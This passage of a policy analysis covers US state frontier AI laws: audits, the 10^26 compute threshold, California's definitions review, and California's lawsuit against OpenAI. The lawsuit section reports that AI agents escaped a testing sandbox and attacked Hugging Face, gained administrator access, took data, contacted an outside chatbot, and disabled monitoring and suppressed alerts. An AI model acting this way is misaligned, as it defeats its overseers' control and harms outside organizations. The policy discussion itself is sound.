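Companies also pay for audits of their financial accounts, so payment alone does not make an audit worthless. Financial audits have more safeguards, however, including a federal board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favorable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the act, so it seems the legislature could use a similar fee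 to pay auditors whom the state selected.

#### Checking paperwork

The most serious problem with Illinois's audit is that it mostly checks a company against the company's own framework. A company that makes weak promises and keeps good records could get a better report than one that makes ambitious promises and sometimes misses them. The audit could therefore give companies even more reason to promise little. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required auditors to identify promises too vague to check, but Illinois does not.

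Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from requiring companies to document their risk management toward requiring them to demonstrate that it works as intended. Some records that look like mere paperwork are still useful evidence, since a company with no record of a promised test may never have run it. The required assessment of internal controls can also reveal that a safety team has no power to delay a release, even if every document is in order.

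Anthropic has proposed a more demanding review. According to the California committee's analysis, Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would give independent evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and have them publish any disagreement with the developer's risk estimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory testing of models above a compute threshold, with the power to block or reverse the release of those that failed. Such testing would address dangerous models directly, whereas the Illinois audit mainly checks whether developers kept their promises. But it would require agreed tests and pass marks, and the lack of these was a real weakness of SB 1047. Until they exist, an outside firm can more easily check whether a company did what it promised.

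A yearly audit may also be too infrequent. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They propose periodic reviews of governance, additional reviews after a major release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring. Illinois requires only the yearly audit, so a company could release several new models before an auditor examined how it had tested any of them.

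## Which models and companies the 10^26 threshold covers

All the duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, including Illinois's audit, apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Few models had reached that level by mid-2025. The leading models of 2026 are probably above it, but developers that keep their models' weights private do not publish how many operations they used in training.

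### Estimating training compute

A *dense* model uses all of its parameters on every piece of text. The usual estimate for such a model is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A *token* is a short piece of text, often part of a word. When a model processes one token, each parameter is used in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula ignores some smaller calculations, which matter only for a model close to the threshold.

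Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^26

The laws cover this model by a small margin. If the developer had stopped training at 33 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.9 × 10^25 operations and the laws would not have applied, although the model's abilities would have been almost the same.

Later training can also push a model over the threshold. A base model that took 8 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, but if its developer then uses 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the laws apply. Much of reinforcement learning consists of the model generating attempts at a problem, which the developer then scores. SB 53 does not specifically mention those attempts, but the natural reading is that they count, because they are part of the computing for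 reinforcement learning. If a developer could exclude them, the model in this example would not be covered as long as they made up at least a third of the reinforcement learning operations.

*Sparse* models are harder to bring within the threshold. A sparse model divides its parameters into groups and uses only some of them for each token, so the formula includes only the active parameters. With 49 billion active parameters, a model would reach 10^26 operations only after about 340 trillion tokens:

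10^26 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14

Training the same model on 35 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, even if the model had more than a trillion parameters in total.

### What 10^26 operations cost

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, publishes the assumptions it uses to convert a number of operations into a dollar cost. It assumes that training uses the Nvidia H800, a data-center chip rated at 989 trillion operations a second, that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 percent of that speed, and that an hour of one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. The table applies those ranges, and their midpoints, to 10^26 operations.

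| | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rated speed | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| Chip-hours | 80 million | 112 million | 187 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.25 | $3.00 |
| Total cost | $120 million | $250 million | $560 million |

Even the favorable figure is well above Heim and Koessler's $70 million estimate, which was based on optimistic chip prices. None of these figures includes the cost of staff or failed experiments.

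With 100,000 chips and the middle assumptions, the run would take about 47 days. The largest companies could do it much faster. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon and Anthropic's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which have the same rated speed as the H800. At that scale, 10^26 operations would take about a week.

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, at 5 to 20 percent of their rated speed on Epoch's assumptions. In the example of a base model with later reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning accounts for 27 percent of the operations but would take about 43 percent of the chip-hours at the midpoints of Epoch's ranges. A threshold in dollars would therefore give reinforcement learning more weight than a threshold in operations does.

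### Fine-tuning another company's model

The compute that SB 53 counts toward the 10^26 threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A company therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one project into two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations. The rule is less clear when different companies carry out the two stages.

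If a travel company downloads a model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses 10^22 more to fine-tune it for customer service, the result seems to be a frontier model, because the total is above the threshold. But under the statute, which AGORA reproduces, a company is a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The travel company used only 1/20,000 of the total, so it is probably not a frontier developer.

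In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) says the law seems to count the original developer's compute when another company fine-tunes its model. He notes that Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively, might then technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one. That reading relies on the definition of a frontier model. The definition of a frontier developer suggests that the original developer's compute doesn't count, and it seems the better guide to who has duties because it is based on the compute the company itself used.

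However, the narrower reading leaves a gap. Curl names Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI as companies that could fine-tune open-weight models and release products near the frontier with little oversight. The original developer would not have to report on a modified version it did not release, so possibly nobody would have to publish anything about that version. SB 1047 would have addressed this with a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning.

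The broader reading can also be hard to apply. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used for Qwen, so a company that builds on Qwen may be unable to tell whether the total exceeds 10^26. Curl suggests counting cumulative compute but limiting the duties to companies with a substantial business in developing AI, such as Google and Microsoft. That would exclude Airbnb, but someone would have to define "substantial".

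### Models above and below the line

In July 2024, the AI developer Cohere observed that no deployed model met the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's order (Cohere, 2024). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above that threshold.

Epoch AI has also published estimates for individual models. They date from mid-2025:

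| Model | Estimated operations | Epoch's confidence | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | High | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Perhaps |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low | Probably not |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta), then still in training | 5.2 × 10^25 | High | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | High | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low | No |

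Epoch's probable range for Claude Opus 4's training compute, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, includes the threshold. If a developer discloses its model's parameter count and amount of training data, or the number of chips and the length of the run, Epoch can calculate the compute fairly directly. Otherwise it may infer compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch checked that method against models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If its estimate for GPT-4.5 were too low by that much, the model would be above the threshold.

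The method is also unsuitable for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores depend partly on how much compute they use to answer. Many of the most capable recent models are reasoning models.

Outsiders know much less about 2026's closed models because their developers publish no training compute figures. Epoch's summary still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. This probably reflects a lack of disclosure more than a lack of larger runs since then. Epoch finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, 25 times the threshold, but this extrapolation is not evidence about any particular model.

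A company's computing capacity offers some indirect evidence of whether the threshold covers it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity of five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These are the most obvious candidates for coverage, although a company with enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations may use them for something else.

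#### How many models will exceed it

Epoch's May 2025 forecast put about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By 2030, the median rises to 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. The forecast extrapolates the cost of the largest training run, the number of notable models released each year, and how many of those come close to the largest.

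The number of models with legal duties could be higher than Epoch's count. Epoch counts a base model and all its fine-tuned versions as one model, while SB 53 requires a new transparency report for each substantially modified version that a frontier developer releases. Epoch also leaves out unannounced models, which the laws can cover. The number of companies covered should grow more slowly than the number of models, because one developer may release several models a year.

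The laws cover only general-purpose models, so a specialized biology model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would probably be exempt. This exclusion seems to have made no difference so far. When Epoch searched for models above 10^25 operations in biology, audio and game-playing, it found no publicly disclosed examples.

### What the revenue test changes

The $500 million revenue test decides which frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Four invented companies show how it works:

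| Company | Largest training run | Revenue | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $3 billion from investors | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | Frontier developer |
| The same start-up, after a large retailer buys it | 2 × 10^26 | $10 billion with affiliates | Large frontier developer |
| Retailer that trains its own small model | 5 × 10^24 | $10 billion | Not covered |
| Developer whose sales take off in 2027 | 8 × 10^26 | $400 million in 2026, $5 billion in 2027 | Frontier developer in 2027, large from 2028 |

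The companies exempt from the main duties are therefore those with plenty of money but few sales, such as a research laboratory that has not yet launched a product or a young company in the year its first product succeeds. Such a start-up may have less experience managing dangerous models than an established developer, which makes the exemption hard to justify on safety grounds.

The affiliate rule brings some companies back under coverage by counting their affiliates' revenue. SpaceX now owns the former xAI, so revenue from rockets and satellites counts toward the former xAI's total.

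*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), from Governor Newsom's working group, uses DeepSeek, as the trade groups did, to argue against tests based on a company's size. It adds that such tests can also catch large companies in other industries that are only exploring AI. SB 53's compute threshold largely excludes those companies. It also weakens the DeepSeek example. Epoch's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 operations included none of DeepSeek's, so the company would have fallen below California's 10^26 threshold whatever its revenue.

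### How a fixed number ages

If the 10^26 threshold is meant to pick out the frontier, it becomes too low as companies train larger models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that it should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of systems. Epoch similarly warns that regulators will have to either raise the threshold or cope with a large number of models.

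If the threshold is meant to find models that could help someone build a weapon, it becomes too high as algorithms improve. A model that can cause mass casualties remains just as dangerous when a competitor releases a larger one.

SB 53 has elements of both purposes. In its review, the state must look for definitions that fit models and developers "at the frontier", but the law defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, regardless of how advanced other models are. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

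The case for raising the threshold seems weak for now. The revenue test limits how many companies have the main duties, and publishing a framework and reports costs little compared with a training run of $120 million or more. A higher threshold might also exempt a model with dangerous abilities.

### Abilities that the count misses

Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argue in a joint essay that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Google DeepMind has an interest in how governments set these thresholds, but the essay's examples are mostly about technical practice and do not depend on the company's view of regulation.

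The state laws count reinforcement learning but give each operation the same weight, which is a problem because some operations add more ability than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10 percent additional training compute, though o1 also spent longer on each answer. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, including a lot of reasoning training, could therefore be more capable than an older one trained with 2 × 10^26.

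Distillation is a larger gap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses its outputs to train a student with 2 × 10^25. SB 53 adds compute when a developer modifies an earlier model, but a new model trained on another's outputs is not obviously a modification. The developer would still have duties because of the teacher, but it apparently would not have to publish a transparency report for the student. If another company trained the student, that company might have no duties at all, since New York dropped the clause that would have covered some distilled models. Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute, although that compute would be hard to trace.

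It is also unclear whether the compute used to generate *synthetic data*, training material produced by another model, counts toward the threshold. Epoch estimates that generating such data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate the data, the total would exceed 10^26 under the European Union's counting method. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its total was only 9 × 10^25. It is similarly unclear whether to count compute used for *reward models*, separate models that score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

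Finally, a developer can make a model much more capable after training ends without adding to its training compute. The developer can give the model more time to work on each problem, or connect it to a web browser and tools for writing and running code. Epoch gives the example of Claude Code, a product in which Anthropic's model works with external tools and databases.

These gaps matter more for companies slightly behind the leaders, especially those that distill or fine-tune other developers' models. If training the leading models took ten or twenty times the threshold, their developers would have duties under any plausible way of counting compute.

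### Who checks the number

A company decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical way to verify reported compute. California's SB 53 doesn't even require companies to state in their documents how many operations training a model took. A company that wrongly concludes it is below the threshold may publish nothing, and the state may not notice.

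Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide whether its rules applied to them. They warn that this design can lead to widespread "null compliance", in which companies decide that the law doesn't cover them.

Cloud providers' records could offer a better check, since they already show which chips customers use and for how long. Ansari rates monitoring through those records as feasible now. But each provider has records only for its own customers, and the method does not cover companies that own their chips, as several of the largest developers do. California's attorney general could also learn about an uncounted model from a whistleblower. Outside estimates are too rough to show whether a model at 1.1 × 10^26 operations crossed the threshold, but a false figure below the threshold would be hard to defend for a model at 10^27, because the number of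 chips alone would make it implausible.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these faults. Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treat compute only as a way to choose which models deserve closer scrutiny. Epoch's essay criticizes the thresholds but predicts that new frontier abilities will keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute.

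Bommasani and colleagues also see a use for compute as an easy initial screen, but advise against relying on it alone. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is more skeptical and says thresholds appeal because they make AI easy for a government to administer. Ease of administration is an advantage in a law that companies must apply to themselves, but it does not make the threshold accurate.

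A compute threshold can wrongly include harmless models or exclude dangerous ones. The first mistake matters less under SB 53, because the developer of a harmless model mainly has to publish documents. The second is more serious, and California cannot correct it quickly because no state agency can apply SB 53 to a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. The European Commission can designate models below its own threshold based on factors such as test results or the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models it has missed. The argument for using compute as a first filter is therefore more convincing in Europe.

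### Other ways to draw the line

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a test that matches the purpose of the law, then considering when a developer can know the result, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. The main candidates do well on different points:

| Test | When the developer knows | Can outsiders check? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Partly, through data-center records | Loose link to danger |
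| Training cost | Roughly, before training | Partly, through accounts and chip prices | Changes with the price of computing |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | After at least some training | Yes, with access to the model | Few agreed tests |
| Number of users | After release | Partly | Misses models that a company uses only internally |
| Company's spending on AI research | From its yearly budget | Partly, through accounts | May miss a small, efficient developer |

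SB 1047 combined a cost test with a compute threshold. Cost is easier for the public to understand, but two companies can pay very different amounts for the same training run, particularly if one makes its own chips.

Tests of dangerous abilities fit the purpose of these laws best, because they would cover small models that are dangerous and exempt large ones that are harmless. But the results come too late to trigger precautions at the start of training, and a developer that feared the results might test less thoroughly. Ability tests therefore seem better as an addition to the compute threshold than a replacement for it.

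A rule that applied to companies instead of models would avoid many of the problems with counting compute. Epoch's essay raises this option but doesn't propose a particular test. One version would cover any company that spent more than a set amount each year on AI research and development. That spending would include synthetic data, reward models, distillation and failed experiments, so nobody would have to decide which operations belonged to which model. Michigan's HB 4668, which uses a spending threshold, comes close to this.

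Such a test would also cover the start-up with $3 billion from investors and little revenue. It would still miss a company that produced a dangerous model cheaply, and companies might argue over what counts as AI research. But it would fit SB 53's main duty well, because a safety framework describes how a company manages risk across all its frontier models.

### California's review of the definitions

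SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that legislators replaced this power with the department's annual recommendations.

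The department must consider:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether a company can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover it;
- how simple the definition is to apply;
- whether people outside the company can verify the answer.

The requirements for early, simple and verifiable answers favor a compute threshold over tests of dangerous abilities. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes. A threshold enacted by Congress could therefore influence California's even without displacing it.

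The statute leaves more room to recommend changes to the revenue test, because the department must try to make "large frontier developer" apply to "well-resourced" developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors is well resourced in the ordinary sense, so the department would have good grounds to recommend counting funding or spending as well as revenue. It could also recommend wording to settle whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the original developer's compute.

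The California Department of Technology accepted public comments on the three definitions until 1 June 2026. In August, California's register entry for the report, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the January deadline and no filing. Even if California's legislature adopted the recommendations, the 10^26 threshold would remain in New York and Illinois law until those states' legislatures changed it.

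## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a cyberattack that the company's AI *agents* had carried out in July. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision. The suit appears to be the first by a state over how a company tests frontier models before releasing them. SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months, but Bonta sued under two laws that apply to businesses of every kind. No court has ruled on his allegations.

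### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. Agents running on those models escaped an isolated testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

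The known damage to Hugging Face was limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents reached five customer datasets that seemed to be connected to the tests, and Hugging Face reported no effect on other customer-facing models or datasets. News coverage of the attack mentions no deaths or injuries.

### What the state alleges

California Attorney General Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, removed safeguards while experimenting with the models, and tested them in an environment they could escape. In the weeks before the attack, he says, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organizations'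 resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

Removing safeguards for a test can be reasonable, because testing a model that refuses to hack reveals little about how well it could. But a developer that removes them depends much more on containment and monitoring, which Bonta says failed. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight.

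OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when Bonta sued, according to IBTimes UK. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That wording could mislead readers into thinking the other incidents were also attacks, but an agent can escape a developer's control without attacking anyone.

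If the allegations are true, some of the other incidents were serious. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists cases involving RubyGems, a repository of shared code, and the Wikimedia Foundation, and says that agents took data from Australian government websites. Agents also gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords. At other organizations, they reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

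Bonta also describes an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, in which an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for two more hours before staff intervened. The episode seems to have done little harm, but it helps Bonta argue that a court should supervise OpenAI's repairs.

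### The two legal claims

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission. To support the allegation that OpenAI misled people, he can compare what the company told the public with what it did.

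The second claim is *public nuisance*, an old legal doctrine covering conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing puts anyone who relies on the internet at risk, and that its potential harm outweighs its social value.

The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. The known intrusions affected particular organizations, so OpenAI could argue that a risk to everyone else is not yet a nuisance. It could add that testing dangerous models before release protects the public. Bonta would probably answer that OpenAI could have run the same tests with better containment.

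Neither law has a compute threshold or a revenue test. A small company whose agents attacked a website could face the same claims, even if it had trained its model with a hundredth of the computing power needed for SB 53 to apply.

### The subpoena and OpenAI's reply

Other states questioned OpenAI before California did. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from the company on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena later that month, announced in its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

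California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of that month (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI sent back little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

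Bonta sued about seven weeks after serving the subpoena. The lawsuit gives him another way to obtain the records, since he can ask the judge to order OpenAI to produce evidence. SB 53 would have helped little here because it does not expressly give the attorney general a right to see unredacted documents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the company's technical and independent reports on the attack and its stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

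OpenAI has some grounds to complain that California singled it out, since Anthropic's agents also attacked outside organizations. But the argument could hurt OpenAI in court, because if the major laboratories had identified the problem before July, the company would find it harder to deny that the attack was foreseeable. The argument also does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own testing.

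Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By 4 December, news outlets had reported no later filing in the case.

### Whether the attack was reportable under SB 53

Bonta does not appear to bring a separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. He could still cite a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but neither of IBTimes UK's two articles on the complaint mentions such a breach.

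AGORA reproduces SB 53's definitions of the four kinds of critical safety incident, and the table applies them to the known facts of the July attack.

| Kind of incident | What else the law requires | Does the July attack fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them | Death or bodily injury | No, because there are no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No, because the known damage was far smaller |
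| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but there are no reported injuries |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | A materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Possibly |

Only the deception category might fit, and the state would have to prove that the model used deception against its own developer. Escaping from a testing environment does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone, and misleading Hugging Face would not count because it is not the model's developer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive the systems that monitor them, but he would need evidence that they did so in a particular incident.

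The exception for tests probably would not protect OpenAI, because the July test measured hacking ability and was apparently not meant to find out whether the models would deceive the company. OpenAI could reply that any hacking test invites a model to get around controls.

The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. An unsupervised cyberattack by hundreds of cooperating agents is some evidence of such a risk, even if this one reached only five customer datasets. OpenAI's own statements might help the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and said capable agents could now take dangerous actions no human had directed.

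A later disclosure may come closer to meeting the definition. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If this happened during ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. The state would still have to show deception and a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The public may never learn whether OpenAI reported any of these incidents under SB 53, because the law exempts such reports from public records requests.

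### Why Bonta may have used older laws

Bonta may have relied on general law because the July attack probably did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, so a claim that OpenAI had failed to report it would have been weak.

SB 53's duty to follow a published framework and its ban on false statements might have applied instead. To use the ban, Bonta would have to connect OpenAI's assurances about its testing to catastrophic risk or to its framework, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law he can simply argue that the assurances misled people. He may also lack the internal records to prove that OpenAI breached its framework, since he accuses the company of withholding information.

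He used general law because it allows a wider range of court orders. He could also have brought a claim under SB 53, since it preserves other remedies. Leaving out that claim suggests that he doubted he could prove a breach of SB 53, or wanted more evidence first. He might still ask the court to let him add it.

### What each law could cost OpenAI

| | SB 53 | General law, as used in this suit |
|---|---|---|
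| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
| Injunction | No express provision | Requested |
| Order to end the danger to the public (*abatement*) | No express provision | Requested |
| Surrender of profits from the misconduct (*disgorgement*) | No express provision | Requested |
| Return of money or property gained unfairly | No express provision | Requested |

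Bonta's suit seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so one violation could cost them $5,000 in total. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, 400 times what Bonta seeks from each defendant. The state would need to prove 200 violations against both defendants to reach that amount.

The total therefore depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack counted as one, they would owe $3.5 million. If the court counted each person OpenAI misled, and there were a million, the total would be $5 billion. These counts are illustrations, and Bonta would have to persuade the court to adopt any of them.

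The injunction could matter more than the money. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests better, monitor them constantly or let outsiders check its safeguards. Such an order would control how the company trains and tests models much more directly than SB 53 does, and could affect customers throughout the country.

A lawsuit has serious disadvantages, though, as a way to regulate AI development. It would bind only OpenAI, so competitors could continue as before. The judge would have no settled technical standards for deciding which precautions were adequate, and might rule years after the attack. Disgorgement could also be difficult, because an unreleased model may have no sales and the state would have to connect OpenAI's profits to the testing.

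General law can also let private parties sue. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, has separately sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies partly on a law that took effect in January 2026. That law bars companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Because the agents did not hack the nonprofit itself, it may have to show why it is entitled to sue.

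Older laws may also have a political advantage, because some bills in Congress that would displace state AI laws include savings clauses for generally applicable laws.

### The Midas Project's allegations

The clearest public accusation that a company broke SB 53 concerns OpenAI's release documents. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the accusation in September 2026, alleging at least three violations. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the allegations and the company's response.

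OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires, in May 2026. In it, the company committed to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign a tier from one to three for each:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

The tier determines which safeguards the company must apply. The Midas Project found no tiers in the published documents for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

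OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, remains the foundation of how it manages serious risks, and the newer document describes how its practices meet particular legal requirements. The company had published assessments under the older policy and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk.

This answer is more convincing for cyberattacks than for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so assessing a model under it cannot replace the missing tier. The gap is awkward because OpenAI released two of the three models in or after the month it lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

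If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately without publishing them, as it might have, it could argue that it had followed its framework. It would still have to show that the assessments it published satisfied SB 53's separate rules on transparency reports.

The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court found one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted each of the 12 missing tiers separately. As of 4 December 2026, Bonta had not announced an action for a penalty under SB 53 against OpenAI or any other company. His office has said it is monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly, so the lack of an announcement does not mean it has cleared OpenAI.

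### Two readings of the first year

The Midas Project's analysis supports the view that SB 53 works by exposing breaches. The small nonprofit compared OpenAI's promises with its release documents and found an apparent gap, without needing a subpoena or a whistleblower. OpenAI then had to defend itself publicly.

Exposure has not yet led to a penalty, however, and OpenAI could avoid similar accusations by removing the tiers from its framework. Bonta's lawsuit may discourage such a change by showing that he will challenge a company whose conduct differs from its promises. He sued despite the industry's importance to the state. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

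The Hugging Face attack supports the opposite view, that SB 53 covers too little. The victim disclosed the attack first, and SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it to the state. The state then had to use a subpoena and a lawsuit to seek details of dozens of other incidents. Since the attack, OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen a safety law, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

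The two readings concern different parts of the law. The framework and transparency reports have made it easier to catch a company that breaks a specific public promise. The reporting rules are poorly suited to accidents during testing, where the state can learn most from failures that hurt nobody.

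## The White House campaign against state AI laws, and Utah's HB 286

No federal statute overrides SB 53 or the laws that take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027, so President Trump has tried to discourage such laws by other means. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he issued Executive Order 14365. It directs federal agencies to sue states, withhold grants from them and look for federal rules that could displace their AI laws. Two months later, his staff pressed Utah's Republican legislators to drop a frontier AI bill, which died in March.

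### What the order can do

An executive order directs federal agencies in using powers they already have. It cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. Each tool in Order 14365 therefore needs its own legal authority. The authorities and deadlines in the table come from *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as published in the Federal Register.

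| Agency and task | Authority | Deadline | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
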